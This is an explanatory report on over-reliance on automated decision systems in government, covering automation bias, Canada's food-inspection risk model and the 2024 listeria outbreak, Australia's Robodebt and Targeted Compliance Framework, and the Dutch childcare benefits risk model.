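# Over-reliance on AI in government decisions, and how to combine automated systems, human judgement and manual fallback

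## How public bodies come to rely on automated decisions, and what can go wrong

Governments make very large numbers of decisions about people and businesses, such as who receives a benefit, who may settle in the country, and which factory an inspector visits next. An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision, or gives a score or recommendation to the official who makes it. The simplest systems apply fixed rules written by people. Others use machine learning to derive rules from past cases, and some of the newest use generative AI to produce text, such as a summary of an applicant's file.

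Canadian public bodies use several automated systems. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency, the federal food regulator, scores food plants with a formula and uses the scores to help decide where to send inspectors. In 2025, Quebec began overhauling its social assistance system through Project UNIR, in which algorithms help determine who is eligible. The federal immigration department uses generative AI to summarise and draft documents. Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart, two critics of such projects, describe in the magazine Policy Options an error in the case of one applicant for permanent residence. The department refused her because it said her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. It acknowledged using generative AI in the refusal, and the tool had got her job duties wrong.

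Over-reliance means following or depending on an automated system more than its accuracy and availability justify, so it depends on facts about the system as well as on how staff behave. An office that accepts nearly every output of a very accurate system may be acting sensibly, but it is too dependent on the system if nobody can do the work when it goes down. The opposite fault, under-reliance, is rejecting a system's output when it is right.

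Both faults lie in how people act, which may not match how much they trust a system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) therefore separate reliance from trust in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the British public sector, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) found the same gap among officials. Some kept using algorithms they had misgivings about, while others ignored algorithms they trusted. Asking officials whether they trust their software is therefore a poor way to learn whether they check it.

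### Ways of dividing the work

Under full automation, the system's decision takes effect without any official looking at it, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients. Tusikov and Haggart write in Policy Options that governments have tended to answer worries about this by promising a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. In a looser arrangement, the system decides on its own while a person monitors it and steps in on exceptions, such as cases that set off an alert. In an even looser one, a person reviews only totals, such as the number of claims refused in a month or the share of refusals overturned on appeal. A reviewer can see from these totals that refusals have doubled, but not that a particular refusal was wrong.

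These labels describe a person's place in the process, but they are a poor guide to how much that person does. An official who has two minutes for each file is formally in the loop but may add almost nothing. Canada's federal government hopes AI will help it cut 28,000 jobs by 2029, and Tusikov and Haggart expect such cursory review to become more common there because staff will have less time to check decisions.

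A hybrid decision model is a fixed division of work in which the system handles some cases or steps and people handle others. Cases can still move between the two. An override is a person's decision to depart from the system's output. Deferral is a rule that makes the system pass a case to a person instead of deciding it, for instance because a document is missing. Designers hope for complementarity, which means that people and the system together decide better than either would alone.

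Combining people and software does not guarantee better decisions. Zerilli and colleagues recommend giving people the parts of a task that call for empathy and judgement, and giving software the calculation. They would let work pass back and forth only where person and machine are about equally good at it. Where the machine is substantially better, they would bar staff from interfering with its outputs, because interference makes the results worse. This last recommendation raises a legal difficulty, discussed below.

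### Automation bias

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. Drawing on four decades of research into how people operate technical systems, Zerilli and colleagues report that the problem seems to worsen as automation improves, and that it affects experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training. Users stay alert when software errs on one case in five, but when it errs on one in a thousand, checking almost always finds nothing wrong, and they learn to see it as a waste of time.

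The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. The Canadian immigration refusal looks like one, but that depends on whether an officer made the decision. The department says its generative tools neither reject applications nor recommend rejection. If so, an officer read the false job duties and acted on them. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no flag. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because the file contains no bad recommendation for an investigator to point to.

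### The 2024 listeria outbreak in Canada

In the summer of 2024, Canadian authorities traced an outbreak of listeriosis, a bacterial infection, to plant-based milk sold under the Silk and Great Value brands. The Government of Canada's *Public Health Notice* lists 20 confirmed cases, 15 people in hospital and 3 deaths. The milk came from a plant in Pickering, Ontario, owned by the contract manufacturer Joriki.

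According to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Statement on the conclusion of the food safety investigation* (2024), the agency carried out no licence inspection at the plant before the outbreak because its 2021 risk assessment had not classed the plant as high-risk. It had visited in response to consumer complaints about mould, off-taste and possible allergens, received in 2018, 2019 and 2023–24. This conflicts with the newspaper investigation behind The Globe and Mail's *The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's reliance on third-party audits is a risk*, which concluded that no inspector had come in the five years before the outbreak. When inspectors examined the plant from June 26, 2024, they recorded condensation on the ceiling and peeling floor paint in the pasteurising areas. They also noted that the plant did not list listeria as a hazard or test its finished product for it, as The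 Canadian Press reported in 2026 from a partly redacted copy of the inspection. Joriki has disputed this, saying that it swabbed the line and tested the product.

The software behind the agency's priorities uses a scoring formula, not machine learning, with weights that draw on surveys of food safety experts. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Audit of Establishment-based Risk Assessment Model* (2025) describes a calculation that starts with the harm each of 18 pathogens does to Canadians in a year, measured in disability-adjusted life years, which combine years lost to early death and to illness. The formula attributes a share of that harm to each type of food, and then to each plant based on what the plant does and how much it produces. It multiplies the plant's share by factors for its safety measures and compliance record, and uses the result to place the plant in one of seven risk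 categories. Planners use the category as one input when they decide on inspections. The Globe and Mail found that about 80 percent of plants fall into the two lowest categories.

Much of the data fed into the model was weak. Companies supplied 12 of the 16 key inputs, and the agency did not verify them. The questionnaire about each plant was optional throughout the period the auditors examined, and a plant that left it blank received the average category for its type of food. Inspectors were meant to review the answers, but in 58 sampled inspections the auditors found no record that anyone had. The worst problems were with complaint and recall records. The database that holds them is more than 20 years old and shares too few fields with the newer systems, so 76 percent of complaint files from April to December 2024 and 77.5 percent of recalls since April 2023 never reached the model. When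 the model showed no complaints or recalls for a plant, nobody reading its score could tell whether there had been none or whether the records were missing.

It is much less certain that these defects explain the Joriki case. The auditors ran an imaginary dairy through the model, and one confirmed complaint about microbes raised its score from 0.3843 to 0.4129, not enough to change its category. It took five such complaints plus a recall of the most serious class to move the dairy up one category. The model takes in only confirmed food safety complaints, and the agency had judged the Joriki complaints to be isolated incidents with no food safety risk, so they might not have counted even with perfect data. Manufactured foods entered the model only in April 2023, so it is unclear how the agency arrived at its 2021 rating. Investigators also never confirmed the primary source of the contamination.

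Tusikov and Haggart therefore go further than the official findings when they attribute the three deaths to reliance on an algorithm and bad data. Lawrence Goodridge, a food safety professor at the University of Guelph, told The Canadian Press that earlier inspection could have prevented the outbreak. That is plausible, since routine inspections are meant to catch problems like a missing hazard plan, but nobody can show that it is true.

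The evidence of missed inspections is stronger for the industry as a whole. The agency's Inspector General later visited 54 food plants, mostly makers of plant-based products. Robertson and Baum (2025) reported in *Federal probe into deadly listeria outbreak finds major flaws with algorithm* (The Globe and Mail) that the agency had never visited 26 of them, although its own instructions called for an annual inspection of every domestic plant. About 40 percent of the 54 were breaking food safety rules, and three had problems serious enough to need an immediate response. A shortage of inspectors also contributed, but a low score gave the agency a respectable reason not to visit a plant, which made the shortage easier to tolerate.

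The 2025 audit nonetheless concluded that the model had effective governance elements. The audit did not cover how the scores fed into inspection planning, which is where over-reliance would occur.

### Why adding a watcher is a weak remedy

Having someone monitor an automated system is an obvious safeguard, but it works less well than people expect. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a short 1983 paper on industrial control rooms and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

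Taking over from an automated system is also hard, because it requires skills that people keep up through practice, and the automation has removed that practice. Losing the ability to do a task unaided after a system has been doing it is called skill decay. Systems also tend to hand over when something abnormal is happening and the task is harder than usual. Bainbridge also observed that most of the people monitoring automation at the time had first done the job by hand, so they had skills that their successors would lack. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

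The argument applies imperfectly to government offices. Unlike a pilot, who has seconds to act, a benefits officer has days and can reopen a file. But an officer who has not assessed a claim from scratch for five years may not notice that a file needs reopening. There is little direct evidence from offices. Zerilli and colleagues narrowed 514 records to 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and were surprised that few of them dealt with automation bias.

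In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that evidence for automation bias in tasks done with generative AI "has accumulated" since January 2025. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about remedies. Research outside AI has proposed making people more accountable for decisions, or designing systems that keep users mentally engaged. For AI itself, some researchers have suggested testing employees periodically, or running "reliance drills" to see whether staff rely on the tool too heavily. How well these measures work depends on the task and the setting. People often delegate to AI because it is convenient, so they have a reason to resist having to work without it. Long-term studies of users are only beginning to appear.

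Ibrahim and colleagues offer rougher evidence. They used three language models to label 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. The number of incidents involving over-reliance rose as AI spread, while their share of all incidents did not fall but did not rise comparably either. This suggests that wider use of AI explains the increase better than worsening habits do.

### From individual lapses to failures of government

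An official who approves a bad recommendation without questioning it has made an ordinary mistake. Such mistakes become a governance problem in several ways, most directly through repetition. A caseworker who misreads a rule gets only their own files wrong, but a fault in an automated system affects every case with the same feature. At the Canadian food agency, one mismatch between databases hid three-quarters of the complaint files. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that when several institutions buy the same product, a single weakness can spread across all of them.

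Over-reliance on automated systems may also be unlawful. Statutes often give an official discretion, meaning the authority to weigh a case and choose. Zerilli and colleagues explain that in British administrative law, only the minister who holds a power, or the minister's own department, may exercise it, unless legislation allows someone else to. Officials also may not "fetter" their discretion by following a policy without considering the case in hand. An official who always accepts the output of an in-house algorithm risks fettering their discretion, while one who always accepts the output of a vendor's product risks delegating the power to a software company. Zerilli and colleagues say only that such reliance "probably" breaks these rules, and in the six other countries they examined, automation bias had not become a major concern in disputes about fair procedure.

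Their own design advice is hard to reconcile with the law, because staff who may not interfere with a system's output have no discretion. The two are compatible only if the system is confined to steps that need no discretion, such as adding up income or checking a date, and the official actually decides the rest.

Reliance can also leave nobody answerable for the result. After the listeria outbreak, the then health minister blamed Joriki, and the agency said companies are responsible for producing safe food. Joriki replied that the agency had never raised concerns about its listeria programme and that independent auditors had reviewed it. Companies pay for such audits, which could lower a plant's risk score, though the agency calls them a minor factor. Keith Warriner, a food microbiologist at Guelph, told The Globe and Mail that the agency had assumed the auditors and retailers had things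 under control, when "none of them had anything under control."

Quebec's Project UNIR eliminated the agents who each followed a client's file from start to finish and split their tasks among officials in different regions. One man killed himself after staff wrongly told him he was ineligible for assistance. The error was human rather than algorithmic, but Tusikov and Haggart argue in Policy Options that having no agent who knew the file made it worse.

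Finally, a public body can lose the ability to decide cases without the system. Manual fallback is a prepared way for people to make decisions when the system fails, when officials stop trusting it, or when a court or minister withdraws it. It is limited by fallback capacity, the number of cases per hour or day that people can decide unaided. A less visible weakness is common-mode failure, in which one fault disables both the main system and its backup. This happens, for example, when a database crashes and the paper procedure starts with looking up the applicant in that same database.

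Some researchers worry that weakened decision-making skills could, over time, leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, though Bengio and colleagues, who report this concern, call such possibilities "highly speculative". An agency's capacity is easier to observe than its staff's skills. After the outbreak, the Canadian food agency committed to inspecting more than 2,400 licensed plants by the fall of 2026, none of which it had inspected before. Its auditors expected preventive inspections of domestic food plants to grow from about 6.5 percent of its planned inspection work to around 15 percent in a single year.

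## Australia's Robodebt: debts raised without a human check

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. At its most automated, it raised debts based on mismatches between two sets of records, and debt collectors sometimes called people about them, without any official having checked whether the money was owed. The scheme used no AI. Its software compared income figures, divided an annual total by a number of fortnights and applied the benefit rules to the result.

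The government eventually conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on this calculation alone. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026) approved compensation for the people affected and put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. Much of what the public knows about how the scheme worked internally comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which was led by Catherine Holmes and heard 115 witnesses.

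### The step that officials removed

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and pursued debts, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind them.

The Department of Human Services compared recipients' declared income with tax office records for years before Robodebt. A mismatch only started an inquiry, according to the Royal Commission's overview of its findings, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023). The department selected the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 a year. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay information before the department decided whether to raise a debt.

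The inquiry was necessary because the two records measured different things. Recipients declared what they earned each fortnight, and the Social Security Act based their benefit on that amount. Employers gave the tax office a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year, so even an accurate total could not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

Under Robodebt, the department still made the comparison, but instead of inquiring into a mismatch itself, it asked the recipient to explain it online. If the recipient did not reply, or gave an answer the system did not accept, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had stated. It did the same when recipients logged on and confirmed that the total was right. Many confirmed it because it was right, and nobody had warned them that the department would use their answer to calculate a debt.

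In 2015 the department ran a pilot and a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when the recipient did not respond. Removing staff therefore does not fully explain the scheme's problems. Before 2015, the officer's duty to get evidence from the employer had protected recipients, and officers without that duty protected them little better than the software did.

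### How averaging created debts

A simplified example shows the error. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the year's other 13 fortnights on benefit with no other income. In this example, a recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight before the benefit falls (the "free area"), and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents (the "taper"). The person declares everything correctly and owes nothing.

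The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Divided by 26, that makes A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work, no benefit paid | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | None | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | None | A$425 |

The person now appears to have earned A$850 more than the free area in every fortnight on benefit, and so to have been overpaid A$425 each time. The false debt is (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 × 13 = A$5,525. The department could also add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,077.50.

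Under the same simplified rules, someone who earns *Y* dollars in a year, all while off benefit, and spends *n* fortnights on benefit gets a false debt of 0.5 × (*Y*/26 − 150) × *n*. This holds when the averaged income is above the free area but not high enough to wipe out the benefit altogether. The debt grows with earnings and with time out of work, so it is largest for people who lost a decent job partway through the year, the group that unemployment benefit is meant to help.

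Averaging does no harm when pay is steady. It would also have been harmless in this example if the employer had told the tax office that the job lasted exactly 13 fortnights, because the software would then have assigned A$2,000 to each of them and nothing to the rest. But employers only had to state the financial year, so an imprecise date could turn no debt into one of several thousand dollars.

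Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year, since it does not coincide with the academic year. The department therefore assumed steady income in a population where irregular income was common.

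### How the burden of proof moved

Before 2015 the department had to find out whether a debt existed, but under Robodebt the recipient had to show that no debt existed, for periods going back about five years. At least when the scheme began, the department's website told people that they needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since gone out of business, and others would not help.

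Many people never knew they had anything to prove, because the department wrote to former recipients at the postal address or online account it had on file, years after they had last had reason to check either. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number to make people respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. The Commission concluded from this that officials could have expected averaging to decide most cases once the system was automated. By January 27, 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had put through the online system.

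The department therefore treated silence, in effect, as an admission. The penalty made this worse, because to charge it lawfully the department needed good evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, and it had only the average. The debt notices also did not explain the calculation, so even someone with a full set of payslips could not easily find the mistake.

The department began operating Robodebt in full in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. Its officers had previously reviewed about that many files in a year.

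### What the government hoped to gain, and what it could lawfully do

The government's concern about overpayments was reasonable. People with irregular earnings find it hard to declare them correctly every fortnight, so some overpayment is inevitable. The manual process left most mismatches unexamined. Human Services counted 866,857 possible overpayments in the three financial years from 2010–11 to 2012–13. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed more than 43 years to review them.

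The proposal to Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers, forecast gross savings of A$1.1 billion from these reviews. That is about A$1,270 per case, too little to pay for much investigation, so the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The wider package of welfare measures was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Apart from the legal problems, the savings forecast was flawed. It treated mismatches as overpayments and overlooked the reviews that officers had already done in each of those years. Those reviews had probably recovered most of the money, because officers had started with the largest discrepancies. The department overestimated the number of debts and their average size. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, and it became clear that the scheme would never reach its savings target.

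Data matching was nonetheless useful, and the courts did not condemn it. The Federal Court's 2021 declaration was narrow. According to Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a debt decision was invalid, subject to certain circumstances, where the government had relied solely on income averaged from tax data. Some people answered a Robodebt letter with their own income details, which the department used to calculate a debt. Beach held that these people had not had an unlawful Robodebt raised against them and agreed that they should receive no compensation. The matching also found some real debts. When the department recalculated without averaging, it found that some other people owed at least as much as it had taken from them.

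In 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, accepted that averaging could still support a debt if further evidence showed that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had declared.

The legal doubts extended beyond averaging. The letters read like legal demands ("You need to tell us"), but the department had not issued them under any of its statutory powers to require information. The Royal Commission also recommended that the government take legal advice on the whole exchange of data with the tax office, which suggests it was not satisfied that every step was lawful. The safest reading is that the department could use a mismatch to choose which files to investigate, as it always had, but could not treat it as a finding. A scheme on those lines would have recovered some money lawfully, but far less than A$1.1 billion at the same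 cost.

### Why warnings did not stop it

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, in-house lawyers at Social Services raised the central objection, advising that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which required actual fortnightly income. A document sent to ministers in February 2015 said the proposal would need a change in the law. But by early March, the draft Cabinet submission said no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the way the department assessed income would not change.

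The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that a general manager at Human Services had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the submission. The Royal Commission had also found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. The anti-corruption body cleared Morrison and three others of corrupt conduct, but that does not settle whether they did their jobs properly.

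Staff who handled the cases could see that the scheme was wrong once it was running. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, feared that the head of Human Services was being misled and wrote to her in February 2017. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes Taylor describing "a very dramatic change" in how the department assessed income and calculated debt. Nobody acted on her warnings, and she retired that July, according to The Canberra Times. A former employee quoted by Riotact (2023) said managers told staff "to shut up and just do our job".

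InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) reported from the Commission's hearings that a tax office director asked Human Services in 2017 to "cease and desist" from using the office's data until the department gave assurances about how it was using them. A Human Services official replied that the government had asked for measures that relied on the data, and that the work had to continue.

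The best chance to stop the scheme came in early 2017. Newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and there was already a report of a young man's suicide. Human Services paused the online system in January, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. Social Services first gave the Ombudsman new legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy secretary of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that this too was serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer either official for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence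 to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules matched the law, and Human Services restarted the system. The inquiry should have protected recipients, but ministers cited its report for the next two years to defend the scheme against critics.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, repeatedly and rightly set aside debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services disagreed with these rulings, so under its own arrangements with Social Services it should have referred them for a possible appeal. Instead it corrected the debt of the person who had complained and went on averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. Human Services had little reason to want the binding ruling that an appeal might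 have produced.

In August 2018, an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave Social Services draft advice that income averaging was not permissible, and the department never had the advice finalised. When a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government's lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt. Human Services recalculated it as zero and hoped this would end the case.

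Individual appeals are a poor safeguard against a faulty rule when the agency can settle each one separately. People who appealed could have their debts corrected, but appealing took confidence and some understanding of a calculation the department had not explained, so the people least able to appeal kept paying. A monthly count of successful appeals might have exposed the pattern, but it would have helped only if someone had been willing to stop the scheme because of it.

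### Software faults and official faults

The software had ordinary defects. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. It could count the same earnings twice when an employer's name appeared differently in two records, and it mishandled certain allowances. The website sometimes went down. The department put off testing the screens with users until 2017, after the full launch, and did not properly evaluate its pilot.

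None of these defects explains the central failure. Even if programmers had fixed them all, the averaged debts would have been just as wrong, because the software was doing the calculation that officials had specified. The Ombudsman's 2017 conclusion that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information" was misleading because that information could not show what anyone had earned in a given fortnight. More advanced technology would not have solved this, because a machine-learning model could only have guessed at someone's fortnightly pay, even if it guessed quite well.

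Automation bias does not explain much either. The Australian staff who looked at individual files often saw the error quickly, and senior officials had legal advice that described it, whereas officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the subject of the next section, followed a risk score. The over-reliance in Australia was in the design of the scheme, which treated a crude estimate as proof, and in a budget that depended on that treatment continuing.

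Automation was still responsible for the scheme's scale. Once each extra case cost almost nothing, the department had no practical reason to limit itself to files where an overpayment was likely.

### Cancelling the debts

The Solicitor-General's advice of September 2019 led the government to settle another recipient's case, known as *Amato*, and to accept a court declaration that averaged income could not establish her debt. On November 19 the responsible minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based only on averaged data. Recipients began a class action the same day.

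The existing debts remained after the government stopped raising new ones. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the class action's claim for repayment. The government then announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The second figure is close to the total of all the unlawful debts, so it seems to include debts that people had already paid, and adding the two figures would probably count that money twice.

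Cancelling debts in bulk was much easier than reassessing each one. Officials needed to know only whether averaging had been used in calculating a debt. To recalculate it correctly, they would have needed fortnightly pay records, which were by then even older than when the department had demanded them from recipients. Cancelling in bulk also meant that the government gave up some money that people did owe. Nobody knows how much, or how many of the genuine debts were large enough to cover the cost of collecting them.

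Compensation has been slower. The Federal Court approved the first settlement, for A$112 million, in June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes it as interest for certain class action members, with legal costs included. The Royal Commission then revealed thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2024, two class action members sought to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

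The government agreed in September 2025 to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and Beach approved the settlement in June 2026. It includes A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost of the scheme to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so much of it is money the government should never have claimed.

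The 2025 settlement illustrates some of the work involved in reviewing such cases individually. Administrators have to sort people by whether their debts were based wholly on averaging, whether they paid anything, and whether a later recalculation was above or below what they paid. People from whom the government took money they did not owe can claim A$1,750 without further proof. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they paid, can claim A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more. A separate category covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt contributed materially to the death.

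About 116,000 people have registered. The administrator expects to spend A$56.9 million, about A$490 per person, and to finish the individual assessments by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme closed. Departments would benefit from considering these figures before they launch an automated system, when planning how they would withdraw it, which a later section discusses.

### Automated cancellations after Robodebt

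A second Australian system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, had problems while the Royal Commission was still under way. It penalises unemployed people who do not meet the conditions of their benefit, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. According to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, each failure can earn demerit points, and enough points move a person into a "penalty zone", where the system can suspend, reduce or cancel payments.

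In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that payment cancellations under the framework had been unlawful. Parliament had amended the law, but the two responsible agencies had not made sure their procedures and computer systems reflected the change. The Guardian reported that the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024. A separate IT fault had wrongly imposed financial penalties on another 1,326 people.

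These numbers are far smaller than Robodebt's, but losing a subsistence payment can do more immediate harm than receiving a debt notice. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, said the effect was likely to be "profound, if not catastrophic". The fault also differed from Robodebt's, whose calculation conflicted with the law from the first day. Software that correctly applies today's law can become unlawful when Parliament changes a section of an act. A caseworker can apply the new section the same week, but software keeps applying the old one until somebody specifies, writes and tests a change.

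The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which runs the framework, paused cancellations in January 2025, according to The Guardian. The Brotherhood of St. Laurence, a charity that works with jobseekers, reports in its statement *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025) that errors led the system to cancel the payments of another 45 people after officials had introduced a pause. Suspending an automated decision changes the system, so it needs checking like any other change.

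IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reported that the department promised not to resume automated cancellations until its systems comply with the law. Cancellations are easier to suspend than most decisions because recipients continue to be paid and the government bears the cost of the delay, whereas suspending decisions on new claims would put that cost on the applicants.

The Ombudsman also found that the department had still not set up its Digital Protections Framework, a safeguard for automated decisions that Parliament had required in 2022 and that was more than three years overdue. A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined how the agencies were remedying the cancellations and how they oversaw the private employment services that make decisions about jobseekers. The department accepted the recommendations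 addressed to it in both reports.

### Australian law in 2026

Two of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations dealt directly with automated decisions. The Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, under which people could seek review of a decision, departments would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

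Progress has been uneven. The National Anti-Corruption Commission notes that the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman are now in force. These matter because officials had misled both Cabinet and the Ombudsman. The general framework for automation does not yet exist. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* records a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the government named the framework among its AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge of developing it.

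Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on September 7, 2026. According to the parliamentary tracker OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess the risks before automating a significant decision and to give affected people a meaningful explanation. A person would have to be able to override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register of systems, give the Ombudsman powers to audit them, and generally forbid agencies from automating discretionary judgements. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) said that month that the government had still made no commitment to such safeguards. That seems slightly too harsh, because the government had promised in July to develop a framework, though that is still far from passing a law.

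An override power alone would have done little to stop Robodebt, because the people with authority over the scheme wanted it to continue. Publishing the rules might have done more, because tax lawyers, welfare groups and academics could have seen from a single page that the department was dividing annual income by the number of fortnights.

Parliament has meanwhile considered going further with automation. Barlow, in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions*, reported that a bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let software make decisions that involve discretion or evaluative judgement. Official guidance for people who commission new laws treats such provisions as a warning sign. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells them to expect Senate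 committees to ask whether an automated system would fetter an official's discretion. The disability bill passed in August 2026 amid a continuing dispute over automation, according to Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*

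## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: officials who followed a risk score

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often ordered them to repay everything they had received. Unlike Robodebt, this case involved machine learning. From 2013 a model scored applications for their risk of containing errors, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores.

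The risk model discriminated against applicants without Dutch nationality, but it only produced a list of files to check. The repayments that ruined these families depended on an aggressive anti-fraud policy and on rules that the courts upheld for years. A parliamentary committee published its report on the affair, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

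### How the model chose applications

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of registered childcare. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance, often before anyone has checked the claim, and works out the final entitlement after the year ends. A mistake missed at the start can therefore grow into a large debt. The office's director said the model was meant to catch errors early enough to prevent this, which was a sensible aim.

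The most detailed account of the model is *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020 by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Its investigators visited the office twice, questioned staff and obtained eight of the model's scorecards. According to the report, software calculated a draft award for each application and turned the drafts into formal decisions once a month. Before each monthly run, the model scored every new application and every change to an existing award. Officials reviewed the riskiest by hand, and low-risk applications went through automatically.

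The tax authority had trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The resulting scorecard gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. The points determined a risk score between 0 and 1, and an application had to score on several indicators to get a high one. Each month, the 100 highest-scoring applications went to officials. The tax authority described the rule somewhat differently to the National Ombudsman, saying that officials in principle checked every application above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below that.

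A model trained this way gives higher risk scores to applications that resemble those the authority has faulted before. If officials had been too strict, or had looked harder at some groups than at others, the scores could reflect that through the training examples. The office was supposed to remove examples that a change in the law had made wrong. As of November 2020 it had never removed one, according to written answers to parliament from the state secretary for finance, a junior minister (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2021).

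One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The state secretary gave two reasons for including it. A criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names, and foreign students had made mistakes when applying for a separate rent benefit. Neither is good evidence about a parent applying for help with nursery fees. The law requires a foreign applicant to live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for that. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this use of nationality was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory.

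A risk score that rises when someone is not Dutch distinguishes by nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike. The government argued in 2021 that a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) rightly rejects this argument.

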